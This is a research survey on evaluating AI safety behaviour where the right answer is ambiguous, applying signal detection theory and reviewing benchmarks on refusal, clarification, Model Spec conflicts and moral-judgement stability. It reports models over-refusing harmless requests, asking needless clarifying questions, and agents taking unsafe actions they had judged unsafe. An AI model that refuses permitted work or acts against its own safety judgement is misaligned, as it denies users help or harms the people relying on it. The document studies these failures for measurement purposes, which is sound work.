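A failure rate only means something if people can say which responses were failures. In ambiguous cases informed people can't agree on that, and what a tester can do about it depends on the reason. There are four common ones:

| Source of ambiguity | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A company tells an AI agent to delete old customer records. The agent can't see whether a court has ordered the company to keep them. | Finding out about the court order |
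| Unclear intent | A user asks how to locate someone else's phone. The user could be the parent of a missing teenager or a violent former partner. | Usually, knowing the user's purpose |
| Conflicting rules | A bank tells its chatbot never to discuss other customers' accounts and always to warn about fraud. A customer is about to pay someone whose account the bank has flagged. | A decision by the bank about which rule comes first |
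| Disagreement about values | A comedian asks for jokes about a recent plane crash. Some people would find them harmless and others cruel. | Nothing, if people already agree on the facts |

More information would fill in the missing facts and usually clarify intent, although users can lie, so their stated purpose is evidence but not proof. But the bank's two rules would still conflict even if the chatbot knew everything about the payment, and people who agree on every fact about the crash could still disagree about the jokes.

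### Caution and discernment

Even when everyone agrees which requests are harmful, a higher refusal rate can mean better judgement or just more caution. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two.

It starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless requests that it refuses. Imagine that every request gives the model some impression of danger. The impressions from harmless requests form one bell curve, and those from harmful requests form another, further to the right. The model refuses whenever the impression passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe its behaviour:

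$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

Here z is the probit transform, as in the comparisons between domains. Discriminability, d′, is the distance in standard deviations between the peaks of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the peaks. The model leans towards refusing when c is negative and towards answering when it is positive.

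Suppose that a model refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones, and that its developer then changes it in one of two ways:

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Change 1 | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Change 2 | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

Both changes cut the failure rate from 10% to 3%, so a test with only harmful requests would score them equally. But Change 1 only lowers the threshold and leaves d′ unchanged. The model refuses more often without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and it now turns away a quarter of its harmless users.

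### What a system prompt changes

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) used this method to study system prompts, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before any user writes to it. Its eight families of prompts told the model to answer directly, refuse harmful requests, clarify unclear ones, rely on evidence, follow the higher-ranking instruction, treat quoted text as data, offer safe partial help, or analyse harmful text without acting on it.

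Each family had three levels of clarity. A vague prompt only named a priority, an explicit one gave conditions for applying it, and the third level added what to do in case of doubt. Each level had three wordings, which made 72 prompts across all families. Thirteen models received the same requests under every prompt, and a judge model labelled the responses.

All 13 models had a lower criterion (c) under the family of prompts to refuse than under the family of prompts to answer, with the average falling from 0.55 to 0.30. For a model with average discriminability, that shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from about 74% to 81% and refusals of harmless ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models more willing to refuse, with c falling from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36 across the three levels of clarity, but discriminability hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41).

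Gupta and Tanwisuth conclude that system prompts mainly move the criterion, c. The evidence is stronger for clarity than for prompt family. Prompt family accounted for 29% of the variance in c that the other factors left unexplained, but only 8% of the corresponding variance in d′. However, the same sampling error in H and F causes twice as much error in d′ as in c, which makes real changes in d′ harder to detect. Measured in standard deviations, the gap in d′ between prompts to answer (2.46) and prompts to rely on evidence (2.25) was nearly as large as the gap in c between prompts to answer and prompts to refuse. But the changes in c mostly went in the same direction across models, unlike those in d′.

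The results for the strongest models are the least certain. The ten open-weight models answered 850 requests, but because of cost, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered only 28 to 30. Only eight of the 28 requests shared by all the models were harmful, so Gemini's d′ of 4.08, the highest of any model, depends on very few cases. The main pattern still held when Gupta and Tanwisuth used only the ten open-weight models, and when they used only the 28 shared requests.

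The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, was also weak. It is a small model from 2024 and was given each response without the request. One human rater agreed with its final labels on 72 of 105 responses (68.6%), but on only 5 of the 27 that the rater considered safe partial help. Even for prompts in the other seven families, the judge labelled about a third of responses as clarifying questions, which seems high for benchmarks whose requests are mostly clear.

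A more basic problem with applying the method to ambiguous cases is that the calculation of d′ and c counts every response except a refusal as an answer. A model that responded to every harmful request with a sensible question or a safe alternative would have a hit rate of zero.

### What goes wrong without agreed labels

H and F require someone to sort the requests into harmful and harmless beforehand. If the sorting is unreliable, d′ reflects errors in the labels as well as the model's behaviour. For example, if a fifth of the labels in each group are wrong, the model that refuses 90% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones will have a measured hit rate of 74% and a false-alarm rate of 26%. Its d′ will drop from 2.56 to 1.29 even though its behaviour hasn't changed.

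Testers need measures that suit the source of the ambiguity. A larger panel of labellers would correct careless mistakes, but it wouldn't help when the definition of harm is loose, as with the copyright requests on which one judge model gave conflicting verdicts. Nor would it help when informed people sincerely split 60% to 40%, because a majority vote would mark a model wrong for giving the minority's answer.

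### Missing facts: does the model look for them?

If a fact is missing, people may disagree about what to do but still agree that the model should check first. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* tests whether models do check, using a benchmark called SAFE. A model is about to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or fraud detection and can inspect a safety report or launch at once. If it inspects the report, it then chooses whether to halt, proceed or fix part of the problem. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failed one loses 150, and halting earns nothing.

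The 900 scenarios span five fields and vary the probability and severity of problems, the cost of inspection and how the evidence is presented. Four models ran each scenario five times. When the report was directly available, Claude Opus 4.8 inspected it in 96% of runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 72%, GPT-5.5 in 68% and OpenAI's o3 in 48%. Severity affected the inspection rate much more than probability did. For o3, the rate rose from 15% when past problems had been negligible to 89% when they had been serious. Raising the probability of a problem from 10% to 70% added 13 to 21 points for the three models that weren't already near 100%.

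The weak response to probability is less strange than it looks. Let p be the probability of a problem that would sink the launch and k the cost of inspecting. A model that inspects, and halts if it finds the problem, gains on average

$$150p - k$$

points compared with launching blind. The numerical costs were 0, 10, 30 and 60 points. At a probability of 10%, looking is worth 15 points, so it pays only at the two lower costs, while at 70% it is worth 105 points and always pays. Probability should therefore change the decision only at costs of 30 and 60, which were two of the five cost conditions, and only for problems serious enough to sink a launch. If that means the upper two of the four severity levels, it comes to about 20% of scenarios, close to the change that the models showed.

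The same calculation means that a high inspection rate isn't automatically safer or better. Declining to give up 60 points to check a report about a probably trivial fault is defensible. The clearest test is one where inspecting loses no points. In a follow-up with 50 selected scenarios, all four models always inspected when this was the case and the evidence created no duty to fix anything. A 60-point deduction for inspecting cut the rate to 18% for o3 and 72% for Opus 4.8.

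SAFE also measures how often a model inspects separately from how often it acts on what it finds. Opus 4.8 inspected most often but halted least often afterwards, in 53% of inspected cases compared with 74% for Sonnet 4.6. Some of this gap probably arises because Opus 4.8 opened many reports on trivial faults, where halting would be an overreaction. It halted every time the finding required it.

The main limitation is that the prompt tells the model evidence may exist and offers it the choice to look. In the customer records example, the agent would first have to realise that there might be a court order.

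### Unclear intent: questions and partial help

When a user's purpose is unclear, the best response is often neither a refusal nor a full answer. Some benchmarks now allow for this. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026), for instance, instructs its judge not to count a clarifying question as a refusal when the request could be either innocent or harmful.

A score that rewards a model for asking questions must also penalize unnecessary ones, or the best strategy would be to ask every time. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) does both. In its ambiguous tasks for agents with tools, the model should ask a question before it changes any data. In its clear tasks, the benchmark records how often a model changes nothing, fails at the task and ends with a question. Gemini 3.1 Pro did this in 17.3% of clear tasks and reached the goal in 81.4%, while Gemini 3 Flash did it in 2.6%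 and reached the goal in 94.2%.

Models may recognise ambiguity without mentioning it. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, such as "Who was the president?" with no year. Most models recognised 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether they were ambiguous. When simply asked to answer the questions, the models almost always did, and none asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous ones.

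The models were probably worse at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones than this implies, because they also called many clear questions ambiguous. In signal detection theory, a model that flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions and 60% of the clear ones would have a d′ of only 0.27, where 0 means it can't tell them apart. The models are also old (GPT-4.1 is among the newest), and a wrong guess about which president the user meant does little harm.

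A single exchange can't show how a model uses the user's answer to its question. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) therefore continues the conversation after an unhelpful first response. The simulated user explains a harmless purpose, challenges the refusal or merely acknowledges it, and a judge scores each reply for safety and usefulness. Comparing the three shows whether the explanation itself made the model more helpful. A model that became just as helpful after a challenge with no explanation would be giving in to pressure rather than learning about the user's intent.

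A model can also give partial help instead of refusing. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give as much help as it safely could. Training penalised unsafe responses according to their severity and rewarded indirect help, such as offering a safe alternative. OpenAI reports that this made GPT-5 safer and more helpful than o3 on dual-use requests, which could serve good or bad ends.

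Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, built a test for this kind of help. It has 115 sets of prompts, each with a harmless, a dual-use and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the dual-use version. A judge model rates how helpful each response is, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and whether it is safe. The score is

$$U = S \times H_{\text{help}}$$

where S is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one. A flat refusal is safe but earns little, and a brilliant unsafe answer earns nothing. On the dual-use prompts, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 0.63, and the average over 20 models was 0.48.

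Models often limited their help by staying on the risky topic but leaving out the details. Judges still often found these answers unsafe, because a general explanation of how something works, or where it is weak, can be enough to help someone misuse it. Responses that turned the request into a safer task and gave concrete help with that task were unsafe much less often.

With this scoring, someone still has to decide whether S is 0 or 1, but they judge the text of the response, which they can read, instead of the user's intent. People who disagree about why someone wants to locate a phone might still agree that advice to call the police is safe.

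### Conflicting rules: using disagreement between models

Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec set out how developers want their models to behave. When two of the rules conflict, no single response is correct, but testers can still find the conflicts. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) did this on a large scale. The team came from Anthropic, its fellowship programme, the research centre Constellation and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab.

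The researchers started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. Language models then wrote requests that put the two values in each pair in conflict. In one, a user about to face a company's board wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs. Following the instruction conflicts with giving sound business advice. Many requests also had versions in which the user already favoured one of the values.

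Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded. For each request, Claude Opus 4 wrote a scale of possible answers, from 0 (strongly against a value) to 6 (strongly for it), and placed each response on it. The disagreement on a request x is

$$D(x) = \max_{v \in \{v_1, v_2\}} \mathrm{SD}(r_1^v, \ldots, r_{12}^v)$$

where r_i^v is model i's score on value v and SD is the standard deviation. If half the models scored 6 and half scored 0, D would be 3. More than 70,000 of about 300,000 requests showed substantial disagreement across most of the models.

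To connect disagreement to flaws in the rules, the team checked responses from five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of April 2025. All five are supposed to follow it, so if they go separate ways the document may be unclear. Three judge models read the full document and voted on whether each response complied. The table shows the percentage of requests with each outcome, where "flagged" means that the majority found the response non-compliant or ambiguous:

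| | Random requests | High disagreement among all 12 models | High disagreement among the OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| No OpenAI model flagged | 76.1 | 39.3 | 17.9 |
| At least one flagged | 23.9 | 60.7 | 82.1 |
| All five flagged | 1.1 | 3.6 | 5.1 |

In a finer breakdown, the share of requests with all five flagged rose from 0.7% at the lowest levels of disagreement to 9.7% at the highest, a 13-fold increase. Zhang and colleagues argue that if five different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that keeps them. They then read examples and found different kinds of gap:

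- **Contradictory rules.** One rule tells models to assume that users mean well, while others tell them to avoid risk. With some sensitive research questions, answering breaks one rule and refusing breaks another.
- **Rules that are too loose.** A user wanted to build weapons for self-defence. Every OpenAI model refused to explain how to make a gun, but only some suggested other ways to stay safe. The judges passed them all, so the document gave no reason to prefer the more useful answer.
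- **Unclear terms.** A parent wanted a homeschool science course without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted a response that left them out because it contained nothing false, and another rejected it because leaving them out was misleading.

Disagreement is a good way to choose which cases to read, but it doesn't prove that the rules are at fault. The models differ in ability as well as in how they interpret the document, and GPT-4.1 mini may make mistakes that o3 doesn't. High-disagreement requests also led to more flags of every kind. The share with all five models flagged rose 4.6-fold between the first and last columns, but the share with at least one flagged also rose 3.4-fold, so part of the increase may reflect harder requests. Since an "ambiguous" verdict counts as a flag, a request that confuses the judges looks like a failure by the models.

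The judges had the same trouble as the models. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of 5,000 responses, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Their agreement was 0.42 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. That is too low for any single verdict to be reliable, but the cases they disagreed on are useful to whoever has to rewrite the rules.

### Disagreement about values: keeping the whole spread

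If people disagree because their values differ, a tester can record how many object to a response instead of deciding which side is right. Suppose 10% of raters object to each response from one model and 45% to each response from another. Under a majority vote, both models have a failure rate of zero, but the average share of objections differs between them.

Such a measure needs many raters per case, but most datasets have between three and five. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) asked 123 people in the United States, chosen for a mix of ages and ethnic groups, to rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to get a chatbot to give unsafe replies. After removing 19 careless raters, the researchers had 104 ratings of each conversation.

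The crowd's majority verdict differed from a safety expert's in 34% of conversations. In 30% the expert said unsafe and the crowd said safe, and in 4% the reverse. The experts also wrote the rating guidelines, so some of the gap may come from their knowledge of company policy rather than different values. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate sincere disagreement from error and badly designed questions.

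*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) focuses on borderline cases. A hundred Americans rated how harmful each of 150 prompts was, from 0 to 100. One divisive prompt asked which objects academic studies most often mention in cases of self-harm. The researchers then tested how well models could predict the ratings. Random guesses were off by 39 points. Given one person's ratings of 100 prompts, GPT-4.1 predicted that person's ratings of the other 50 with an average error of about 20 points. The error was about 25 points when the model was given the group's average ratings instead, so a single consensus score loses information about individuals.

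However, a model that predicts people's ratings accurately may not respond well. It could forecast exactly how many people would object to the comedian's request and still have no basis for deciding whether to write the jokes. The result also depends on who does the rating, since a hundred members of the public may be the right panel for offensive humour but not for drug doses.

### Consistency and matched pairs

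Some tests check whether a model's decisions are consistent with each other instead of judging each one separately. The simplest checks whether the model treats paraphrases of the same request alike. If two wordings lead to opposite decisions on 20% of requests, and each request has one right answer, then at least 10% of the decisions are wrong, whichever decision is right in each case. Uppaal and colleagues found that small changes in wording often switched responses to dual-use requests between safe and unsafe.

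Checking for consistency is useful for finding faults but can't show that a model is safe, because a model can be consistently wrong, as the replay of Mythos 5's attack showed. In the stress test, for example, all of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges found that this broke the rule to present any point of view. That verdict is debatable, since the document also asks for factual accuracy.

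A stricter test uses matched pairs, in which the tester changes one relevant fact and checks whether the decision changes in the right direction. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 pairs of situations in which an AI agent is about to take an action, such as uploading a file. The situations in each pair differ in only one fact, such as whether company policy permits the upload. Two people checked 120 of the pairs, and both approved 105 of them on every point.

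Chen and colleagues presented each pair in three ways. They asked the model to judge whether the action was safe, to approve it or stop, or to carry on with the task however it liked. Sensitivity is the difference the fact makes, in percentage points. For the judgement it is

$$\Delta = P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe})$$

and for the other two it is the fall in how often the model takes the action when the fact makes it unsafe:

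| Model | Judge the action | Approve or stop | Carry on freely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 73.2 | 68.0 | 42.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 70.6 | 46.0 | 40.1 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 58.8 | 36.1 | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 54.8 | 27.9 | 19.6 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 53.9 | 45.0 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 52.8 | 40.9 | 10.8 |

Every model responded less to the fact when free to act than when giving a judgement. In the most extreme case, GLM-4.7-Flash blocked 59.4% of unsafe actions when judging them but took 98.3% of them when carrying on with the task. Testing only its judgements would not have shown how often it took unsafe actions.

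The sensitivity score is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, so it mixes a model's ability to tell safe actions from unsafe ones with its willingness to block actions. GLM-4.7-Flash blocked only 0.6% of safe actions in its judgements. Its d′, which measures the ability to tell them apart, was about 2.75, and its c, which measures reluctance to block, was about 1.14. The model could therefore distinguish safe from unsafe actions quite well but was very reluctant to block anything.

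Matched pairs could be especially useful for disputed cases, because people who disagree about the right response may still agree on which way a particular fact should shift it. For example, clinicians who disagree about when a chatbot should give out diet plans would agree that a history of disordered eating calls for more care. SameFact doesn't test this use, because both halves of each pair have an agreed verdict. A version for disputed cases would need agreement only on which way the fact should shift the response, and raters could check that before any model was tested.

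## Do results from clear-cut domains hold where the safe choice is unclear?

A model that fails on 1% of clear-cut cases can seem barely affected by wording and pressure, yet often change its answers on ambiguous cases. This can happen even if a new wording shifts the model's underlying tendency equally in both kinds of case, because that shift hardly changes the failure rate when the rate is close to zero.

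### Why clear-cut cases can hide sensitivity

Statisticians often measure such a tendency in logits. The logit of a failure rate p is the natural logarithm of the odds of failure, which are the chance of failing divided by the chance of not failing:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1 - p}$$

Adding one logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but its effect on the failure rate depends on where the rate starts. The last column shows how many runs of each wording a researcher would need for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference:

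| Original failure rate | After adding one logit | Increase in points | Runs needed per wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 0.2 | about 9,900 |
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 | about 1,000 |
| 10% | 23% | 13 | about 120 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 | about 66 |

A test with 100 runs per wording would probably detect the shift in a case where the model's choices are split, but miss it in a clear-cut one. Similarly, a vulnerability profile from clear-cut cases may look flat because every rate is near zero, even if one stressor affects the model far more than the others.

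Ambiguous cases could also look less stable because of chance. Two runs of an identical prompt give different results 2% of the time if the failure rate is 1%, and half the time if it is 50%. The judge may also be less consistent in ambiguous cases, as with the copyright requests. If a case is finely balanced, even a small edit may change the right answer. Finally, models may really be more sensitive to edits in these cases, perhaps because their training didn't make clear what to do. The shift would then be larger in logits as well as in percentage points.

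### Moral scenarios with and without a clear answer

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) made the founding comparison between clear-cut and ambiguous cases in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. Their MoralChoice survey has 687 low-ambiguity scenarios and 680 high-ambiguity ones, each offering two actions. In one low-ambiguity scenario, a driver can wait for a pedestrian or accelerate and hit them. In one high-ambiguity scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life. The researchers put each scenario to 28 models in six forms, combining three question templates with both orders of the actions.

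They measured uncertainty with entropy, which is 0 if a model always picks the same action and 1 if it picks each half the time. QF-E is the average entropy within a single question form. QF-C measures how similar the model's choices are across forms, with 1 meaning identical. It follows from the definitions that

$$H_{\text{overall}} = \text{QF-E} + (1 - \text{QF-C})$$

where the left side is the model's entropy over all the forms together. This separates two kinds of indecision. Suppose that one model picks each action half the time in every form. A second picks the first action 90% of the time in three forms and 10% of the time in the other three. Both are split evenly overall, but the first has a QF-E and a QF-C of 1, while the second has about 0.47 for each. The first model is undecided, and the second is fairly sure of itself whenever it answers but changes its mind with the form of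 the question.

Most models chose the common-sense action in the low-ambiguity scenarios and were uncertain in the high-ambiguity ones. A few, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, still had clear preferences there, favoring one action over the other by roughly 80 to 20 on average.

By the floor argument, the models should be less consistent in the ambiguous set, but their QF-C was much the same in both sets. This is probably because some of these early models struggled with the question format itself. Scherrer and colleagues read the answers of the smallest OpenAI models and found that the inconsistency came from the order of the options and the choice of template, which would cause trouble in any scenario.

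The two sets also differ in how they were written and checked. GPT-4 wrote the low-ambiguity scenarios, while an older OpenAI model expanded 100 handwritten examples into the high-ambiguity set. Annotators confirmed that one action was clearly better in the low-ambiguity scenarios, but the ambiguity of the second set relied on the researchers' design.

Later results fit the floor argument better. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reused the question templates and found that most models answered consistently across question types in low-ambiguity scenarios, but much less consistently in high-ambiguity ones.

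Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added irrelevant text instead of changing the question. Before each MoralChoice scenario they placed a short story with a pleasant, neutral or unpleasant mood, such as an encounter with a foul-smelling drunk at a railway station. They read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so random sampling can't explain the differences. The table shows the effect of the unpleasant stories. The average shift is the typical change in probability for a scenario, in points, regardless of direction:

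| Model | Right action, clear cases, no story | Right action, clear cases, with story | Average shift, clear cases | Average shift, ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 98.6% | 1.4 | 11.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 95.5% | 3.3 | 16.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 95.4% | 5.1 | 20.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 66.0% | 30.7 | 16.4 |

For Qwen3, the fall from 98.3% to 95.4% is about one logit. Starting from 50%, one logit would be a change of 23 points, close to the 20.4 points that the model showed in ambiguous cases. The same calculation for Gemma 3 gives 15 points, against an actual 16.3. A floor effect could therefore account for most of the difference in these two models. The calculation is rough because it treats averages over hundreds of scenarios as single cases, and because not every ambiguous scenario starts at 50%.

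Llama 3.2 is a reason not to rely on the pattern, because its clear-cut answers moved almost twice as much as its ambiguous ones. The researchers averaged each scenario over both orders of the options, so a confused model that always picked option A would score 50%. Its score would drop sharply if it had started at 96%, but would barely change if it had started near 50%. This may have happened to Llama 3.2, which is a very small model, though Shaw and colleagues don't test the idea.

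In ambiguous cases, whether there was a story at all mattered more than the story's mood. For Qwen3, a neutral story caused an average shift of 20.2 points, almost the same as an unpleasant one.

In *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompts*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) tested whether rewording opinion questions changes models' answers. They wrote 200 questions, each with five paraphrases that people had checked, and had five models answer yes, no or neither. DeepSeek Reasoner and Gemini 2.0 Flash were the most stable, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B were more sensitive to phrasing. Alhetelah and Ahmad conclude that training and reasoning design matter more than model size, but five models that differ in many ways are weak evidence for this. The study also can't show whether the same models would be steadier on questions with a clear answer, because all its questions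 ask for opinions.

### When a few words make a clear case unclear

A model can also look stable on ambiguous cases because it doesn't notice that they are ambiguous. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour from earlier research and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the behaviour from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Some of the average ratings were:

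| Behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.4 | 3.8 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.9 | −3.9 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.5 | −3.8 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | −2.8 | −4.0 |
| Setting traps to kill rats | 1.2 | −1.6 |

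Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original descriptions, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. The edits moved people's ratings by 2.2 points on average, but GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.4. Because the edits changed the facts, this result shows that the models respond too little to changes in meaning. It isn't evidence that they are oversensitive to phrasing.

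The edits also turned many clear cases into disputed ones. Across the 30 descriptions, people's average rating was 2.9 points from the neutral midpoint before the edits and 1.1 after, and the typical spread of opinions grew from 1.6 to 2.2. GPT-4o-mini's ratings stayed near the extremes, at 3.8 points from the midpoint before and 3.5 after. A tester who had compared the model with people only on the clear cases would have expected nearly perfect agreement on the disputed ones.

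One reason for caution is that some of the altered descriptions are absurd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito, and people may have picked the midpoint because they didn't know what to make of them. Another is that all four models are old. Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of it trained on data from psychology experiments, already reacted more than GPT-4o-mini did, with average changes of about 1.2 points.

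### Ten domains with very different scores

A comparison of safety domains seems at first to show that models do well when the rules are clear and badly when they have to use judgement. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, wrote ten safety policies and used software from his company, Aymara AI, to generate 25 prompts per policy that might provoke a violation. Twenty models answered them and a model judge marked each response as safe or unsafe. Contreras then dropped 24 prompts on which the judge had been inconsistent. The table shows the percentage of safe responses:

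| Domain | Average | Lowest and highest model | Prompts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7 | 77.3–100 | 3 |
| Malicious use | 91.8 | 68.0–100 | 0 |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1 | 68.2–100 | 3 |
| Illegal activities | 84.6 | 52.0–100 | 0 |
| Self-harm | 79.5 | 50.0–100 | 3 |
| Copyright | 76.6 | 27.3–100 | 3 |
| Child and animal abuse | 75.0 | 43.5–95.7 | 2 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0 | 8.7–100 | 2 |
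| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8 | 20.0–90.0 | 5 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3 | 9.1–45.5 | 3 |

Contreras argues that developers have protected models well in areas with a long history of content moderation, such as misinformation and hate speech, but that protection is weak in areas that require judgement or balancing competing values.

Developers have given misinformation more attention than impersonation, and its rules are also clearer, so either could explain the gap in scores. Law may also matter, since Bugaud found lower failure rates in domains with dedicated criminal statutes. The ranking doesn't follow ambiguity closely. Informed people are hardly split over child and animal abuse, yet its score was 16 points below that of hate speech.

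Another difference is how strict the policies are. The policy on professional advice forbids medical, legal or financial advice without a clear disclaimer. This rule is quite clear, and a model breaks it even if the advice is sensible. The privacy policy treats impersonating public figures as a violation, although Contreras acknowledges that developers may see some of it as satire. The models apparently received only the prompts and not the policies, so some of their low scores may reflect disagreement between developers and Contreras about the rules rather than poor judgement in hard cases.

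Dropping the inconsistent prompts also removed some of the most ambiguous cases. Professional advice lost a fifth of its prompts, including one from a user who had found a lump and wanted to know whether to worry, while malicious use and illegal activities lost none. The remaining scores are therefore more reliable but less informative about ambiguous cases.

### Comparisons within one subject

A better comparison would keep the subject the same and vary only how clear the answer is. Two 2026 studies nearly do this, though neither is about safety.

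De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had two sizes of Google's Gemma 4 judge 15,000 pairs of arguments, with both arguments in each pair on the same topic. People had already rated the arguments, so the gap between their ratings shows how clear the better choice was. The models judged each pair twice, with the order of the arguments reversed the second time. A reliable judge should choose the same argument both times:

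| Model | Choice changed with order, smallest gap | Choice changed with order, largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 4B | 35.1% | 22.7% |

Both models were less stable on the close pairs, and a difference in subject can't explain this. Chance may explain part of it, because the models' answers are partly random and a close decision is more likely to change the second time. Even among the clearest pairs, the smaller model changed its choice in more than a fifth.

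van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, assigned the blame to the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one. The researchers then edited the posts in 11 ways. Small surface edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than chance would produce, since the models disagreed with themselves on 8.3% of unchanged posts. Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%.

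Verdicts that blamed only the other party changed least often, 8.9% of the time, while verdicts that blamed no one changed 54.0% of the time. This suggests that the models are much less stable when nobody is clearly in the wrong. The order is more trustworthy than the exact figures, which don't match the reported overall rate. The models blamed only the other party in 55.6% of posts, and verdicts in the next most stable category changed 29.8% of the time, so the overall rate should be at least 18%, but van Nuenen and Sachdeva report 12.4%.

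They also ran each of 200 unchanged posts 15 times on each model to see which posts the model's verdicts varied on. For posts where the model almost always gave the same verdict, they estimate that an edit changes the verdict 15% to 25% of the time. For posts where the verdicts varied much more, the estimate is 35% to 55%.

Most of that difference could be chance. The less settled posts in this estimate have about as much entropy as a 65 to 35 split between two verdicts, which would make two runs of the same unedited post disagree 45% of the time. For the settled posts, the figure is about 3%. Subtracting chance leaves 12 to 22 points for the settled posts, so the edits themselves may have had a larger effect there. Chance would explain somewhat less if a model's verdicts on a post were spread over more than two options. Still, a raw count of changed verdicts can make ambiguous cases look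 more sensitive to wording than they are.

These comparisons are decent evidence that answers are less stable when the right choice is unclear, even within one subject. There is much less evidence that wording has a larger effect on the model's underlying tendency in those cases. Neither study tested whether stressors that push a model towards unsafe actions in clear cases also do so in unclear ones.

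### Whether a changed answer is an error

If several answers are acceptable, a model that switches between them hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. In one of the forum posts, a man said he had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, because caffeine made her very anxious. He ended by asking whether he was in the wrong, and three of the four models blamed no one. When the researchers replaced his question with the statement "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four models blamed him.

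Reasonable people could give either verdict, and the new ending might be relevant, because a man who is sure he did nothing wrong may be less open to his girlfriend's side of the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva accept that changing the verdict after this kind of edit can be a reasonable response to new information.

That defence doesn't work when the detail is plainly irrelevant. On 100 unedited posts, moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts, though the location of the instructions has no bearing on who was to blame for an argument. The rate would probably be lower on typical posts, because the sample had equal numbers of posts for each verdict and so included more posts with unstable verdicts. Even if both verdicts are acceptable, two people with the same dispute could get opposite advice for no good reason, and someone who wanted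 a particular verdict could retell the story until they got it.

The problem is more serious for an agent that acts. Experts might accept either deleting a disputed file or keeping it, but deletion can't be undone. If an irrelevant phrase in the prompt determines whether the agent deletes the file, the company can't predict when it will lose files. It seems fair to call this behavior unreliable even when nobody could say that any single choice was unsafe.

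Some apparent changes in a model's verdict come from forcing it to choose. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that model judges turn abstentions and hedged answers into verdicts for one side. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave models the posts without asking for a verdict, 21% of the responses to unedited posts didn't assign blame. A model that would always explain both sides might look inconsistent in a test that allows only two answers.

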